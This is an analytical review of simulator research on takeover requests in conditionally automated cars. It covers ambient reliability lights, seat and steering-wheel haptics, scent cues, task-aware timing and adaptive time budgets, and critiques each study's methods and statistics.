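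The Ulm drivers merged the stages too, which Figalová and colleagues consider desirable. But if most drivers don't act until the strip turns orange, a strip without yellow would give them the same four seconds. The yellow stage may even do harm, because some drivers found yellow and orange hard to tell apart, and people who have learned to ignore yellow may start to ignore orange.

Drivers on real roads would have more reason to ignore the light than those in the simulator, which issued a takeover request about every four minutes. If a car issued one request an hour but gave as many false alarms as the simulator, 21 an hour, a request would follow about 5 per cent of yellow lights, 10 per cent of orange ones and 25 per cent of red ones. Commuters might well stop looking up when the light changed, whatever its colour.

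### Whether the light improved takeovers

Figalová and colleagues judged the takeovers by *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. Abrupt braking produces high jerk. For each takeover, they divided the standard deviation of the jerk by its average and put the results on a common scale.

The two groups did not differ over the ten takeovers as a whole (*p* = 0.897). The claim of better takeovers is based on an interaction between group and time (*p* < 0.001, ω² = 0.023), meaning that the two groups' scores changed differently during the experiment. Figalová and colleagues report that jerk rose in the control group during the second half but stayed stable in the group with the reliability light. They conclude that the light kept people driving carefully.

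In the follow-up comparisons, the control group's tenth takeover was rougher than each of its other nine. All of the group's remaining significant differences involve the seventh takeover, which was unusually smooth. The supposed decline in driving thus depends heavily on the last takeover rather than on a steady rise in roughness. No comparison between the two groups was significant, so the researchers could not show that drivers with the light did better on any particular takeover. However, the strict statistical correction for so many comparisons could have hidden a real difference.

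The score is also doubtful. Jerk is positive when acceleration rises and negative when it falls, so it averages close to zero over a manoeuvre that starts and ends at a steady speed, and dividing by that average gives erratic results. Ignoring the sign would avoid this, but Figalová and colleagues do not say whether they did.

A peer reviewer asked Figalová and colleagues whether they had checked that drivers could take over reliably. The published paper reports jerk but not takeover times, collisions or missed requests, so readers cannot work out the takeover buffer.

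Even if the takeovers did improve, the cause may have been the earlier warning rather than the light itself. Drivers with the light got seven seconds' notice before each request, while the control group got no notice. If the request came as the car ahead began to brake, 100 metres away, and the automation held its speed, drivers had about five seconds before a collision. The light would then have more than doubled the time available to prepare, yet the scores changed surprisingly little. A fairer test would give the control group a quiet tone seven seconds before the request, with the same false alarms as the light.

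The two groups' instructions also differed, since the researchers advised only the drivers with the reliability light to monitor the system and predict requests. On the other hand, they kept the light off during practice, although earlier guidelines they cite recommend training drivers with such displays. Unfamiliarity with the light could have hidden an early benefit.

### Whether the light added workload

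The groups did not differ significantly in their workload ratings (*p* = 0.57), in theta power at the front of the head (*p* = 0.22) or in alpha power further back (*p* = 0.62). Figalová and colleagues conclude that the light does not increase workload, but the experiment may have been too small to find a difference.

The degrees of freedom in the published statistics imply that the comparison of ratings included only 32 people. With 16 in each group, the test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if Cohen's *d* were about 1.0, which is larger than the conventional "large" effect. It would fail to detect a medium difference of 0.5 about 70 per cent of the time. To show that the workloads were practically equal, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the data ruled out a difference of that size.

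The light could also have burdened drivers in a way that these measures missed. Drivers set their own pace in the letter search, so anyone who found the light demanding could search more slowly and feel no busier. Figalová and colleagues did not analyse search performance or track where people looked. One driver complained that the light made it impossible to concentrate on the letters. The control group also had a lit strip, so the comparison can't show whether a glowing windscreen frame is itself a burden.

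### What other lights have achieved

The study by Gonçalves and colleagues at the University of Leeds tested a light that gave no advance notice of takeover requests. Forty-one drivers used a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway while searching for arrows on a touchscreen. On one drive, a band of light along the top of the dashboard glowed steadily blue during automated driving and pulsed red when the car requested a takeover. On the other drive, the car made the request with a short tone. The same symbols appeared on the dashboard on both drives.

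The light did not improve takeovers. Drivers had both hands on the wheel after 2.16 seconds on average with the light and 1.93 seconds with the tone, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.074). They switched off the automation after 3.46 seconds with the light and 3.36 seconds with the tone. The switch-off times may hide differences, because the car released control only after it had detected a hand on the wheel and enough glances at the road. There was also no obstacle ahead, so the drivers had little reason to hurry.

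The light may have been better than the tone at drawing drivers' attention to the road. After a request, drivers' first look away from the touchscreen went to the road about 35 per cent of the time with the light and 25 per cent with the tone. With the tone, they more often checked the dashboard first. The steady blue glow did not make them trust the automation more or look up less when another car cut in.

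A light that only shows what the automation is doing thus seems to work about as well as a tone. If the reliability light in Ulm did help, it was probably because it gave drivers advance notice, which a car could also do in other ways.

Huang, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Designing Transparency for Automated Driving*, used green, yellow and red light to show the automation's uncertainty to 54 people in a simulator. The light was steady for some, blinked for others, and "breathed" (slowly brightened and faded) for the rest. People rated their workload higher when the light blinked or breathed than when it was steady. The pattern had no significant effect on reaction time, braking, distance from a collision or lane-keeping.

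The workload result is less certain than its *p*-value of under 0.001 suggests. With 54 people in six groups, a test that counts each person once has 48 degrees of freedom for error, which reflect how many independent observations are available to estimate chance variation. The workload test has 95, so Huang and colleagues must have counted people more than once. Still, the result is plausible, because peripheral vision is sensitive to movement and a light that keeps changing is hard to ignore. The study had no group without a light, so it can't show whether a steady light adds workload.

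Huang and colleagues recommend breathing lights where safety is the priority, partly because the lights raised skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal. That seems premature, because none of their takeover measures improved. Written explanations, such as a message that fog was limiting visibility, helped more. Drivers who saw them reacted sooner and stayed further from a collision, although they kept their lane less steadily and rated the car as less useful.

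Another simulator experiment, from 2023, used light to show the level of automation, with white for manual driving, blue for Level 2 and cyan for Level 3. Thirty-two people drove with dashboard icons alone, with added steady lights, and with added lights that blinked briefly when the level changed. Workload ratings were almost identical, and people liked the steady lights best. During Level 2 driving, when they should have been supervising the car, they answered text messages ten times with icons alone, seven times with blinking lights and five times with steady ones. These numbers are too small to show that the lights helped. Most of those who answered messages knew they weren't supposed to but thought they could manage, and a clearer light would not change that.

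### When the light is wrong

Every takeover request in the Ulm experiment followed the full sequence of colours, so drivers never experienced a sudden request under a green light. Most said they were comfortable concentrating on the letters because they knew the system would warn them. That reliance was justified in the simulator, but on the road it would leave them badly prepared for a failure that the automation did not foresee. Figalová and colleagues call for tests of how such failures affect trust before anyone puts the light in a real car.

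Those failures would be hard to avoid. The colours in the simulator followed a script, whereas a real car would have to estimate its own reliability. It could probably do so in gradually thickening fog, but cargo lying in the road around a bend might give it no time to turn the light yellow. A light that works well for months in predictable conditions could make drivers less ready for the times it fails to warn them.

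It is also unclear how showing uncertainty affects trust. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites one study in which a simple human-like symbol raised trust and another in which abstract bars lowered it and drivers took control sooner. Lower trust can be good if the automation is performing poorly, so researchers need to check both the average level of trust and whether it rises and falls with reliability.

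Drivers can also watch the display instead of the road. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) reports an experiment in which people watched a video on a head-up display. They monitored the road less well when a bar beside the video showed uncertainty, and better when the video was interrupted in uncertain situations. The bar was useful when combined with these interruptions. An ambient light should compete less with the road for attention than a bar does, but the Ulm experiment could not test this because it did not use eye tracking.

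Participants in all these experiments were busy with tasks or frequent takeovers, so the results are evidence about distraction rather than drowsiness. A driver whose eyes have closed may not notice a faint change from green to yellow.

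## Seat vibration and takeover warnings chosen by driver state

A driver absorbed in a film may miss a light at the edge of vision but will probably notice the seat shaking. Swiss researchers tested seat vibration in a system called AdVitam. One module used it to inform drivers about the road while the car drove itself. Another chose the form of the takeover request, which could include vibration, based on the driver's physical state. In a simulator experiment with 35 drivers, the information made people better at spotting potential problems, but the system did not improve their takeovers.

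### Four groups in one simulator

The data come from *A dataset on the physiological state and behavior of drivers* (Meteier, Capallera and colleagues, 2023), which covers this experiment and the five that prepared for it. The six experiments included 346 drivers in total.

In the final experiment, the car drove at Level 3 for two ten-minute stretches, first in the countryside and then in a city. At certain moments, drivers did a memory task on a handheld device, pressing a button when a letter matched the one shown two letters earlier. The rest of the time, they had to watch the road. The car requested one takeover in each stretch.

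| | Standard request (symbol and chime) | Request chosen by software |
|---|---|---|
| No extra information | Neither module | Adaptive request only |
| Light, seat vibration and icons | Information only | Both modules |

Four equal groups would have had about nine drivers each.

Drivers with the information module had a dashboard light that showed how difficult conditions were overall. The seat vibrated to warn them about obstacles and poor lane markings, and icons on the handheld device showed the type and severity of each problem. Capallera, Angelini and colleagues describe how such a seat can convey several things at once by varying the location, frequency and strength of the vibration. For example, one pattern can indicate where an obstacle is, and another how worn the lane markings are.

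The information module is mostly preventive, because it works during the whole drive and doesn't wait for the driver to become inattentive. But AdVitam also adapts its information to the driver's physiological state and the surroundings (Capallera, Meteier and colleagues, 2023, *A Contextual Multimodal System for Increasing Situation Awareness and Takeover Quality*). The experiment therefore compares a mostly preventive module with a fully adaptive one.

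### How the software estimated driver state

Electrodes recorded the drivers' heartbeat and skin conductance, and a sensor measured their breathing. The software calculated features from the last 90 seconds of these signals, such as how much the intervals between heartbeats varied. Every second, it used these features to estimate the drivers' fatigue, mental workload, emotional state and situation awareness.

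People's bodily signals differ at rest, so each stretch began with a 90-second baseline, in which the driver only watched the road and the car could not request a takeover. The software then calculated how much each feature had changed from its baseline. A heart rate of 85 beats per minute, for example, is a rise of 25 for a driver with a baseline of 60 but 5 for one with a baseline of 80.

This correction treats the driver's starting state as normal. A driver who gets into the car exhausted may therefore still seem normal an hour later. The second baseline also came after the first ride and its takeover, so it may have included leftover stress or tiredness.

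The 90-second window makes the estimates steadier but slower to reflect changes in the driver's state. If a driver stops the memory task 10 seconds before a takeover request, the other 80 seconds of data still come from when the driver was doing it.

To train the software, the researchers needed recordings of people in known states, and they produced those states in the earlier experiments:

| State | How the researchers produced it |
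|---|---|
| Stress | A stranger sat beside the participant during manual driving |
| High mental workload | Participants counted backwards in twos from 3,645, or did memory tasks of varying difficulty, at Level 3 |
| Fatigue | Participants slept less than six hours the night before, and others more than seven, then watched the road for an hour at Level 3 |

Capallera and colleagues report that the software's estimates in the final experiment were consistent with what the researchers had manipulated, which during the rides was mainly the memory task. This suggests that the software could detect when drivers were busy with that task. A car can often detect that a driver is busy without electrodes, for example when a film is playing on its own screen. The experiment was a much weaker test of the fatigue estimate because it did not vary how much participants slept.

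### How the software chose a warning

The method for choosing a warning comes from *Machine Learning Agent to Recommend the Best Modality for Takeover* (de Salis, Meteier and colleagues, 2022). In the study, 15 drivers each took over control nine times in a simulator, with a fixed obstacle about seven seconds ahead. Every takeover request showed a symbol on the dashboard, combined with a chime, a vibrating seat or both. Some drivers had sunny weather and others had rain. Between requests, the drivers did a memory task by sight or by ear, or watched the road.

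De Salis and colleagues combined reaction time and the largest steering angle into one score for takeover quality. They discarded rounds in which drivers did badly at the memory task, because those drivers were probably not engaged in it. After further cleaning, 80 of a possible 135 takeovers remained. They used 64 to train a *random forest*, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kept 16 to test it.

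The model predicted takeover quality from 22 physiological features, the weather and the form of the request. To choose a warning, the software ran the model three times, once for each combination of signals, and picked the combination with the best predicted score. The software therefore had no simple rule such as "shake the seat if the driver is tired", and it is hard to say why a particular driver got a particular warning. In the final experiment, the software kept updating its recommendation and used the latest one when conditions became severe enough to require a takeover.

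On the 16 test takeovers, the model's mean squared error was 0.0261, compared with 0.0600 for a method that always predicted the average. This is a large improvement, but the test was very small. A companion paper by de Salis, Meteier and colleagues, *Predicting Takeover Quality in Conditionally Autonomous Vehicles*, predicted the two parts of the score separately. Its model improved the prediction of reaction time by 42 per cent, but that of steering angle by only 9 per cent.

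A model that predicts takeovers well is still of little use for choosing a warning if the warnings lead to similar results. Here the model predicted that the best combination would score, on average, only 4.95 per cent better than the worst. If the score runs from 0 to 1, as normalised scores usually do, that gap is at most about 0.05, while the model's typical error was 0.16. Some of that error would affect all three predictions equally and cancel out, but the choice between them still depended on very small differences.

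The software also recommended the symbol and chime in 10 of the 16 test cases, all three signals in four, and the symbol and vibration in two. In the final experiment, the comparison drivers received the symbol and chime as the standard request. If the software recommended signals in the same proportions in that experiment, five in eight "adaptive" requests were identical to the standard one. The average predicted benefit over the standard request would then have been at most about 2 per cent, and an experiment with 35 drivers has practically no chance of detecting a difference that small.

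In a production Level 3 car, the choice of signals would matter even less. UN rules already require vibration within four seconds of the start of a takeover request, so software could choose the signals only until then.

*Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA*, by Pakdamanian, Hu and colleagues, describes a system that gives drivers gentle advisory warnings at an earlier stage and adapts the type of signal to the context. The warnings are meant to keep drivers from missing a takeover request or being startled by it.

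### What each module achieved

Drivers who received the information module's lights, vibrations and icons identified more of the potential problems around the car and trusted the car more.

The first result shows that the information reached drivers, which matters, but it doesn't show that they had built up their own picture of the traffic. Participants said aloud when they noticed something that might limit the automation, and two experimenters coded the type, severity and location of each problem mentioned. But the icons on the handheld device already showed the type and severity, so a driver could read "poor lane markings" off the device and say it without looking at the road.

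The adaptive requests had no such benefit, and Capallera and colleagues found no positive effect of the system on takeover quality. Comparing the 17 or 18 drivers who had a given module with those who did not would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if Cohen's *d* were nearly 1. Comparing the nine or so drivers who had both modules with the nine who had neither would require a *d* of about 1.4 for the same chance. The experiment, which Capallera and colleagues call preliminary, could thus have missed quite large benefits, and it provides very little evidence about whether the modules work better together.

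The rides may also have been too easy. Ten minutes is hardly long enough to become drowsy, and participants spent part of that time watching the road at the researchers' request. Many drivers without the information module were probably fit to take over anyway, so there was little for either module to improve.

An earlier AdVitam experiment tested a much simpler preventive measure. Before an hour of simulated Level 3 driving, half of the participants read printed material about the limitations of automated cars. They were more aware of their surroundings in critical situations than those who had not read it, according to SocietyByte's *Autonomous driving* (2021), an article on the project. Half of the participants also had an app that described the driving environment, but how useful they found it depended on what else they were doing. Printed instructions need no sensors and cannot distract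 the driver during the drive, although people may forget them after a few months.

### Vibration that describes the road

In *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis from Rice University, Pandey (2021) tested vibration as the only source of information. The thesis appeared on a preprint server in March 2026, but the experiment took place during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Participants sat in a simulated Level 4 car and played the touchscreen game Fruit Ninja while the car passed through five road and traffic scenarios. Some participants felt vibrations that signalled each scenario, and others had no cues. Pandey then tested their situation awareness by asking what was happening on the road, what it meant and what would happen next.

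Pandey designed seven vibration patterns, with names such as Jackhammer, Heartbeat and Oncoming. Before the main experiment, people tried patterns on two types of vibrating device, and Pandey recorded which patterns they confused. This step matters because a vibration has no obvious meaning, so drivers must learn that one pattern stands for roadworks and another for an approaching car, and still remember the difference weeks later.

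Participants with the cues answered more questions correctly and looked up at the road less often than those without them. They did not find the vibrations disruptive, were satisfied with the device, and played the game about as well as the others. The vibrations therefore caused little annoyance or loss of concentration, at least in a single session.

Looking up less often is a benefit at Level 4, where the car can bring itself to a safe stop, but it could be a drawback at Level 3. A driver who relies on the vibrations may know that there are roadworks ahead but not which lane is free, and will need to find out within seconds if the car requests a takeover. The cues would also have to be reliable, since a driver who seldom looks up is less likely to notice a danger that the car has missed. Pandey's participants never had to take over, so the experiment could not test either problem.

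### Air pressure and vibration on the steering wheel

Liu, Shangguan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Cognitive Workload and Driver Performance*, compared two kinds of touch cue on a steering wheel. They covered the wheel with silicone pads containing small air sacs, which inflated to press gently against the hands, and vibrating motors. Twenty-seven drivers, averaging about 25 years old, drove in a simulator. After 10 to 15 seconds of automated driving, the car requested a takeover, and the driver had to change lanes to avoid a stopped vehicle ahead.

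Each driver experienced nine types of request. One used only a beep and two used only a touch cue. The other six combined a beep with air pressure or vibration on the left side, the right side or both sides of the wheel. A cue on one side meant the driver should move to that side.

| Request | Average workload score |
|---|---|
| Beep only | 58.3 |
| Air pressure or vibration only | 45.6 |
| Beep with air pressure or vibration on both sides | 32.1 |

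Drivers reacted faster to a beep combined with a touch cue than to either cue alone. The combination also did better on workload, although those figures need some caution. Liu and colleagues give average frustration scores of 4.8 out of 20 for the combined requests and 9.3 for touch alone, but report that the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.56).

Reaction time did not differ significantly between air pressure and vibration. Neither did workload when the cues indicated a direction. The paper's abstract says that air pressure reduced mental demand and frustration more effectively, but the reported tests do not support this. Liu and colleagues also found that drivers went faster after vibration and suggest that the vibration made them anxious. That is possible, but speed is a very indirect measure of anxiety, and drivers may also accelerate to complete a lane change.

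All 27 drivers moved to the correct side when the directional cue was on the right. When it was on the left, 21 did so with vibration and 24 with air pressure. Some drivers felt vibration on one side as vibration of the whole wheel, so they could not tell which way to go. Vibration plausibly has this weakness because it spreads through a solid rim more easily than local pressure does, but a difference of three drivers is too small to establish that air pressure is clearer.

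Liu and colleagues attribute the mistakes on the left partly to habit, because people who drive on the right are more used to changing lanes to the right. This seems doubtful, since those drivers normally overtake on the left. Six of 27 drivers chose the wrong side in a simulator with nothing to distract them. On a motorway, a lane change to the wrong side could cause the crash that the takeover request was meant to prevent.

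A Level 3 driver who is holding a book or a phone will not feel a touch cue on the wheel. The drivers in this experiment could easily keep their hands on the wheel because they had waited only a few seconds and had no other task. The seat is a better place for a takeover request because the driver is nearly always in contact with it.

### Peppermint and sound

Drivers can notice a smell whatever they are looking at or listening to. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a peppermint scent could support an audible takeover request after 20 minutes of monotonous Level 3 driving. The 18 participants, whose average age was 23, watched the road in a simulator and had no other task.

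In one arrangement, the car gave only a short beep. In another, a signal on a hidden screen prompted an experimenter to release the scent when the beep sounded. In the last, the signal came three seconds before the beep. Wang and colleagues chose three seconds because people in an eight-person pilot test had noticed the smell about that long after the spray.

| | Beep only | Scent signal with the beep | Scent signal 3 seconds earlier |
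|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who noticed the scent | 0 of 12 | 8 of 13 | 2 of 8 |
| Average takeover time | 3.78 s | 3.18 s | 2.12 s |
| Collisions | 6 of 12 | 7 of 13 | 3 of 8 |
| Annoyance, from 1 to 7 | 4.08 | 3.09 | 3.86 |
| Perceived effectiveness, from 1 to 7 | 4.08 | 5.09 | 4.57 |

Drivers seem to have done best on takeover time and collisions with early scent, but the scent is unlikely to be the reason. Only two of the eight drivers in that arrangement remembered smelling anything. Each arrangement also had its own driving scenario, so the early-scent drivers may have had an easier one. Technical failures left only 33 of the 54 planned trials, and just two people completed all three arrangements. The takeover times come from even fewer trials, only six of them for early scent. Wang and colleagues rightly decline to rank the arrangements.

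The experiment is more useful for showing how hard it is to time a smell. A chime reaches the driver almost at once, while a scent must first drift through the cabin. The scent then lingers, so the researchers had to ventilate for at least five minutes before the next trial. If drivers have only 10 seconds to take over, smell is unsuitable as the main warning when it is delayed by three seconds or when most drivers never notice it. Wang and colleagues used it only to support the beep.

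Annoyance was lower with scent than with the beep alone, although the ratings overlapped a great deal. A short experiment cannot show how people would feel about a car that smelled of peppermint every day. The researchers also excluded people with asthma, allergies or blocked noses, which a carmaker could not do with its customers.

Scent may be more promising for drivers who are asleep or nearly asleep. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues in which 60 people received peppermint scent together with sounds and vibrations to wake them from light sleep before a takeover. A scent released early and gradually could in principle begin to rouse a driver before a loud takeover request, and the car would not need to time it to the second.

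### When touch works better than sight and sound

Touch is most useful when the driver's eyes and ears are busy. Yang, Deng and colleagues write in *The Effects of Multi-modal Takeover Request on Distracted Drivers’ Takeover Performance* that a driver can easily miss the usual symbol and chime if other sounds compete with them. Someone watching a film with headphones on may miss both but should still feel the seat vibrate.

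The largest recent experiment among these favours touch more generally. In *HMI efficiency, usability and workload during take-over in AVs*, Rodak, Kruszewski and Niedzicka tested visual, audible, personalised audible and touch-based requests with 81 people in a high-fidelity simulator. Touch looked most promising for reaction time, workload and users' opinions. Pratticò (2025), however, reads the literature as favouring requests that combine several signals, especially sound and vision. The two views are compatible, since a signal can be the best one on its own and still work better with another. On Liu's steering wheel, for example, touch alone gave lower workload ratings than a beep alone, and the two together gave the lowest.

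Older experiments on manual driving, which Pandey reviews, also found advantages for touch-based warnings. In a 2006 study of lane-departure warnings, drivers reacted faster to a vibrating seat than to a sound or to both together. They found the vibration least annoying but trusted the combined warning most. In another study from that year, drowsy drivers reacted sooner and strayed less far from their lane when the steering wheel vibrated and applied a turning force than when they were warned by a rumble-strip sound or a head-up display. These drivers already had their hands on the wheel and needed to make only a small steering correction.

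Touch warnings work less well when drivers have to interpret them. A shaking seat can easily mean "look up", but drivers may struggle to tell from it whether to move left or right. In a 2017 experiment that Pandey cites, drivers who were asked to take over touched the wheel and began to steer sooner after a simple vibration than after one that moved across the seat to indicate a direction. This result and the errors on Liu's wheel suggest that a car should use touch to get the driver's attention, and that drivers should get directions from words, symbols or the view of the road.

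Drivers may also confuse one vibration with another. AdVitam used seat vibrations to describe lane markings and obstacles, and its software could also use them for a takeover request. A driver who has felt the seat buzz for several worn lane markings may assume that the next buzz is about another one, and lose a second or two before seeing the symbol on the dashboard. Pandey recommends conveying information by vibration alone, so that drivers can distinguish it from takeover requests, which usually combine several signals.

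## Takeover requests timed to the driver and the task

AdVitam's software chose which signals a takeover request should use, while other researchers have asked when the request should come. Whatever signals the car uses, a takeover can go badly if the request arrives when the driver is halfway through a text message, or if it leaves too few seconds for a driver who reacts slowly.

A car can fit a takeover request to the driver's task, either by waiting for a natural break or by interrupting the task. It can also adjust the time budget, issuing the request earlier when it predicts a slow response. The evidence for both adaptive designs comes from driving simulators.

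### Waiting for a break in the task

At Level 3, drivers can alternate between driving and using a phone instead of doing both at once, as they would in manual driving, so the moment of switching matters more. *Let Me Finish before I Take Over* (Wintersberger, Riener and colleagues, 2018) proposes an "attention aware" system that issues takeover requests at task boundaries, the moments between one piece of a task and the next, such as just after the driver sends a message. The system also shows the request on the phone or tablet the driver is using.

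Wintersberger and colleagues conclude that takeover requests timed to the driver and the task have the potential to reduce stress, improve takeovers and increase trust. Their simulator experiment measured 18 drivers' takeovers, bodily signals and opinions. The sample is small, so the conclusion is tentative, but the idea makes sense. A driver interrupted while typing a sentence may finish it first, and two seconds of typing leave two seconds less for the takeover.

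Lapoehn (2016), in *Interaction design for nomadic devices in highly automated vehicles*, reports that 33 drivers on a simulated motorway took over better when the request also appeared on their own devices. Such a request would also reach a driver watching a film on a phone, which the UN rule on suspending displays does not cover.

A break in the task does not always free the driver's hands. For example, a driver who has just sent a message may still be holding the phone. In a simulator study for a 2018 doctoral thesis, Wandtner found that tasks occupying both the eyes and the hands made takeovers worse, especially when drivers first had to put something down.

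Waiting for a break also takes time. If the car detects 30 seconds ahead that its permitted stretch of motorway is ending, and the driver needs a time budget of 10 seconds, the car can wait up to 20 seconds for a break, which is enough for most text messages. With only 12 seconds' warning, it can wait two. If the driver hasn't reached a break by then, the car must issue the request anyway, so this method can improve the timing of some requests but can't guarantee good timing for any particular one.

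### Interrupting a film

A film may run for many minutes without a useful break, so the car would have to interrupt it. Köhn, Gottlieb and colleagues tested such interruptions in *Improving take-over quality in automated driving by interrupting non-driving tasks* (2019). In their simulator, 53 people did tasks on the car's built-in screen during automated driving. When the system interrupted the tasks, people reported better situation awareness and reacted faster during takeovers. The benefit was greatest for tasks that took little effort, such as watching films.

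Stopping the task was not enough, so Köhn and colleagues had to show the driving scene on the screen instead. Research on manual driving had suggested that stopping the task might be enough, because a driver whose screen freezes will normally look back at the road. Showing the scene is a useful addition to the UN requirement to suspend the display, since a Level 3 driver faced with a blank screen may wait for the film to resume. Interrupting the video also helped in the earlier experiment with head-up displays.

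The reason interruptions helped is less clear. The improvement in awareness was self-reported, and Köhn and colleagues question how much situation awareness affects takeovers. The interruption may have worked partly as an early warning, giving people time to sit up and put their hands near the wheel.

Frequent interruptions would also defeat the purpose of Level 3, which is to let people do something other than drive. If the car interrupts a film whenever it might need the driver to take over, drivers will see many interruptions that turn out to be unnecessary, or will watch on their phones instead.

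### Rules for where and when to warn

Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, propose rules for adapting both the location of the warning and the time budget. They derived the rules from two experiments with fixed settings, so none of their drivers used an adaptive system.

In the first experiment, 29 drivers typed city names or searched for a letter L among Ts on a tablet. Seven seconds before an obstacle, a warning appeared either on a head-up display or on a second tablet to the right of the steering wheel. Drivers took over after 2.59 seconds on average with the head-up display and 2.78 seconds with the second tablet. They missed 3 warnings on the head-up display and 15 on the second tablet. Counting each missed warning as a seven-second response increases the average difference to 0.62 seconds (*p* = 0.005).

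These results favour the head-up display for everyone, and Gomaa and colleagues recommend it as the default. But elsewhere in the paper they recommend the lower display when a fast reaction matters most, which contradicts their figures.

They also suggest switching displays according to the driver's gaze, based on two groups of drivers identified by their eye movements. One group missed 4 warnings and the other missed 14. According to the results section, the group with 4 misses looked at the road for longer, but the discussion attributes long looks at the road to the group with 14, so a carmaker could not base a reliable rule on this grouping.

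In the second experiment, 37 drivers each took over 12 times, with a time budget of 4, 8 or 12 seconds and a visible countdown. There was no hazard ahead, and drivers took control by pressing a button on the wheel. Subtracting the average time left from the budget gives their average takeover time.

| Time budget | Time left after takeover | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 1.27 s | 2.73 s |
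| 8 s | 4.61 s | 3.39 s |
| 12 s | 8.27 s | 3.73 s |

Tripling the time budget lengthened the average takeover by only a second. Part of that increase is an artefact, because drivers with a four-second budget could not take longer than four seconds. Most of the extra time was left over as takeover buffer. Gomaa and colleagues treat the larger buffer as evidence of better takeovers, but a longer budget almost automatically leaves a larger buffer.

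The researchers recommend giving drivers 12 seconds to take over in complex surroundings, such as busy city streets, and 8 seconds in simple ones. But their tests did not show that extra time helps more in complex surroundings, which they would need to show to justify different time budgets. Drivers felt more rushed with 4 seconds than with 12, but the time budget had no significant effect on where they looked or how steadily they steered and held their speed. The results support giving everyone more than 4 seconds, but provide little evidence about who needs 12.

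The driver's task made no significant difference to takeover time in either experiment, although the difference in the first was close to significant (2.84 seconds for typing and 2.53 for searching, *p* = 0.06). This weakens the case for setting the time budget by type of task. It doesn't contradict the findings on handheld objects, because the experiments compared one screen task with another.

### The Delft experiment

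Most experiments and production cars give every driver the same amount of time to take over. Researchers often choose 7 seconds, and Mercedes gives its Level 3 drivers 10, according to *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025). But in a 2019 meta-analysis cited in the paper, takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Fatigue is one cause of slow takeovers.

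Liang and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, studied how much buffer time drivers need on top of their takeover time. Their 57 participants rode in a simulated Level 3 car at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. After 30 to 60 seconds, they heard three beeps and received a message to take over because of a crash ahead. They had to move into the left lane, pass the crash and move back.

Each driver took over nine times. The motorway had 0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre, and the driver did one of three versions of a memory task, comparing the position of a blue box with earlier positions. The time budget was always seven seconds. Takeover time ended when the driver turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or moved a pedal by more than 10 per cent. Of the 513 takeovers, 466 were usable for a companion paper, Liang, Kästle and colleagues' *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance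 in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025).

Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, steered more sharply, felt less safe and thought they had too little time. Harder memory tasks made drivers feel more at risk and brought them closer to a collision, but did not significantly change how hard they braked or whether they thought they had enough time. Adapting the time budget only to traffic might therefore help considerably, and it would not require monitoring the driver, since the car already has to track the vehicles around it.

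Drivers with a takeover buffer of five or six seconds were the most satisfied, perceived almost no risk and steered more gently than drivers with short buffers. Liang and colleagues conclude that five to six seconds is probably the best buffer and that a longer one adds little.

Their design can't establish this. Since the budget was always seven seconds, a buffer of five or six means that the driver reacted within one or two. Quick drivers may also have been more skilful or already watching the road. The experiment shows that fast takeovers went better, but not that slow drivers would do as well if the request came earlier. It also can't show the effect of buffers longer than about six seconds, because there were none.

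### The rule for an adaptive time budget

After each takeover, drivers used a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked, from 10 seconds less to 10 seconds more. For example, a driver who was given 7 seconds, took over after 4 and wanted 2 more had a preferred time budget of 9 seconds, which left a preferred buffer of 5 seconds after the takeover.

Drivers who took over in about one or two seconds preferred a median buffer of 6.35 seconds. Those who needed three to seven seconds preferred 5.30. Liang and colleagues turned these medians into a rule:

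time budget = predicted takeover time + 6.35 s, if the prediction is 3 s or less

time budget = predicted takeover time + 5.30 s, if the prediction is more than 3 s

A driver whom the car expects to need 2 seconds gets 8.35 seconds, and one whom it expects to need 4 gets 9.30. The researchers also fitted a straight line to drivers' preferences:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 s

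| Predicted takeover time | Budget under the rule | Budget on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 8.35 s | 7.86 s |
| 3.0 s | 9.35 s | 8.72 s |
| 3.1 s | 8.40 s | 8.81 s |
| 4.0 s | 9.30 s | 9.58 s |
| 6.0 s | 11.30 s | 11.30 s |

Under the rule, the time budget drops by 1.05 seconds when the predicted takeover time goes just past three seconds. A driver predicted to need 3.1 seconds therefore gets less time than one predicted to need 2.9. The budget does not return to its earlier peak until the prediction reaches 4.05 seconds. Small prediction errors around three seconds, where many drivers fall, would therefore move the budget in the wrong direction.

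The drop comes from dividing drivers into two groups and giving each its own median. Nothing suggests that people's needs change at three seconds. The fitted line would make a better rule because its buffer shrinks gradually, from 5.86 seconds for a two-second takeover to 5.30 for a six-second one. Its close fit (*R*² = 0.95) doesn't show that it predicts individual preferences well, because the researchers fitted it to the median takeover times of groups of drivers, and individual preferences vary much more.

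Liang and colleagues checked the rule by comparing its budgets with the ones drivers said they preferred, but no driver experienced an adapted budget. The average error was 13 per cent smaller than with a fixed seven-second budget, and the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 16 per cent smaller. They appear to have used the same drivers' answers to create the rule and to check it, which usually makes a rule look more accurate than it is. They also seem to have used measured takeover times, whereas a car would have to predict them.

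Seven seconds was a weak baseline because drivers generally wanted longer, so some of the improvement must come from giving everyone more time. A fixed nine seconds might have done nearly as well. Comparing the adaptive rule with the best fixed budget would show how much adaptation adds.

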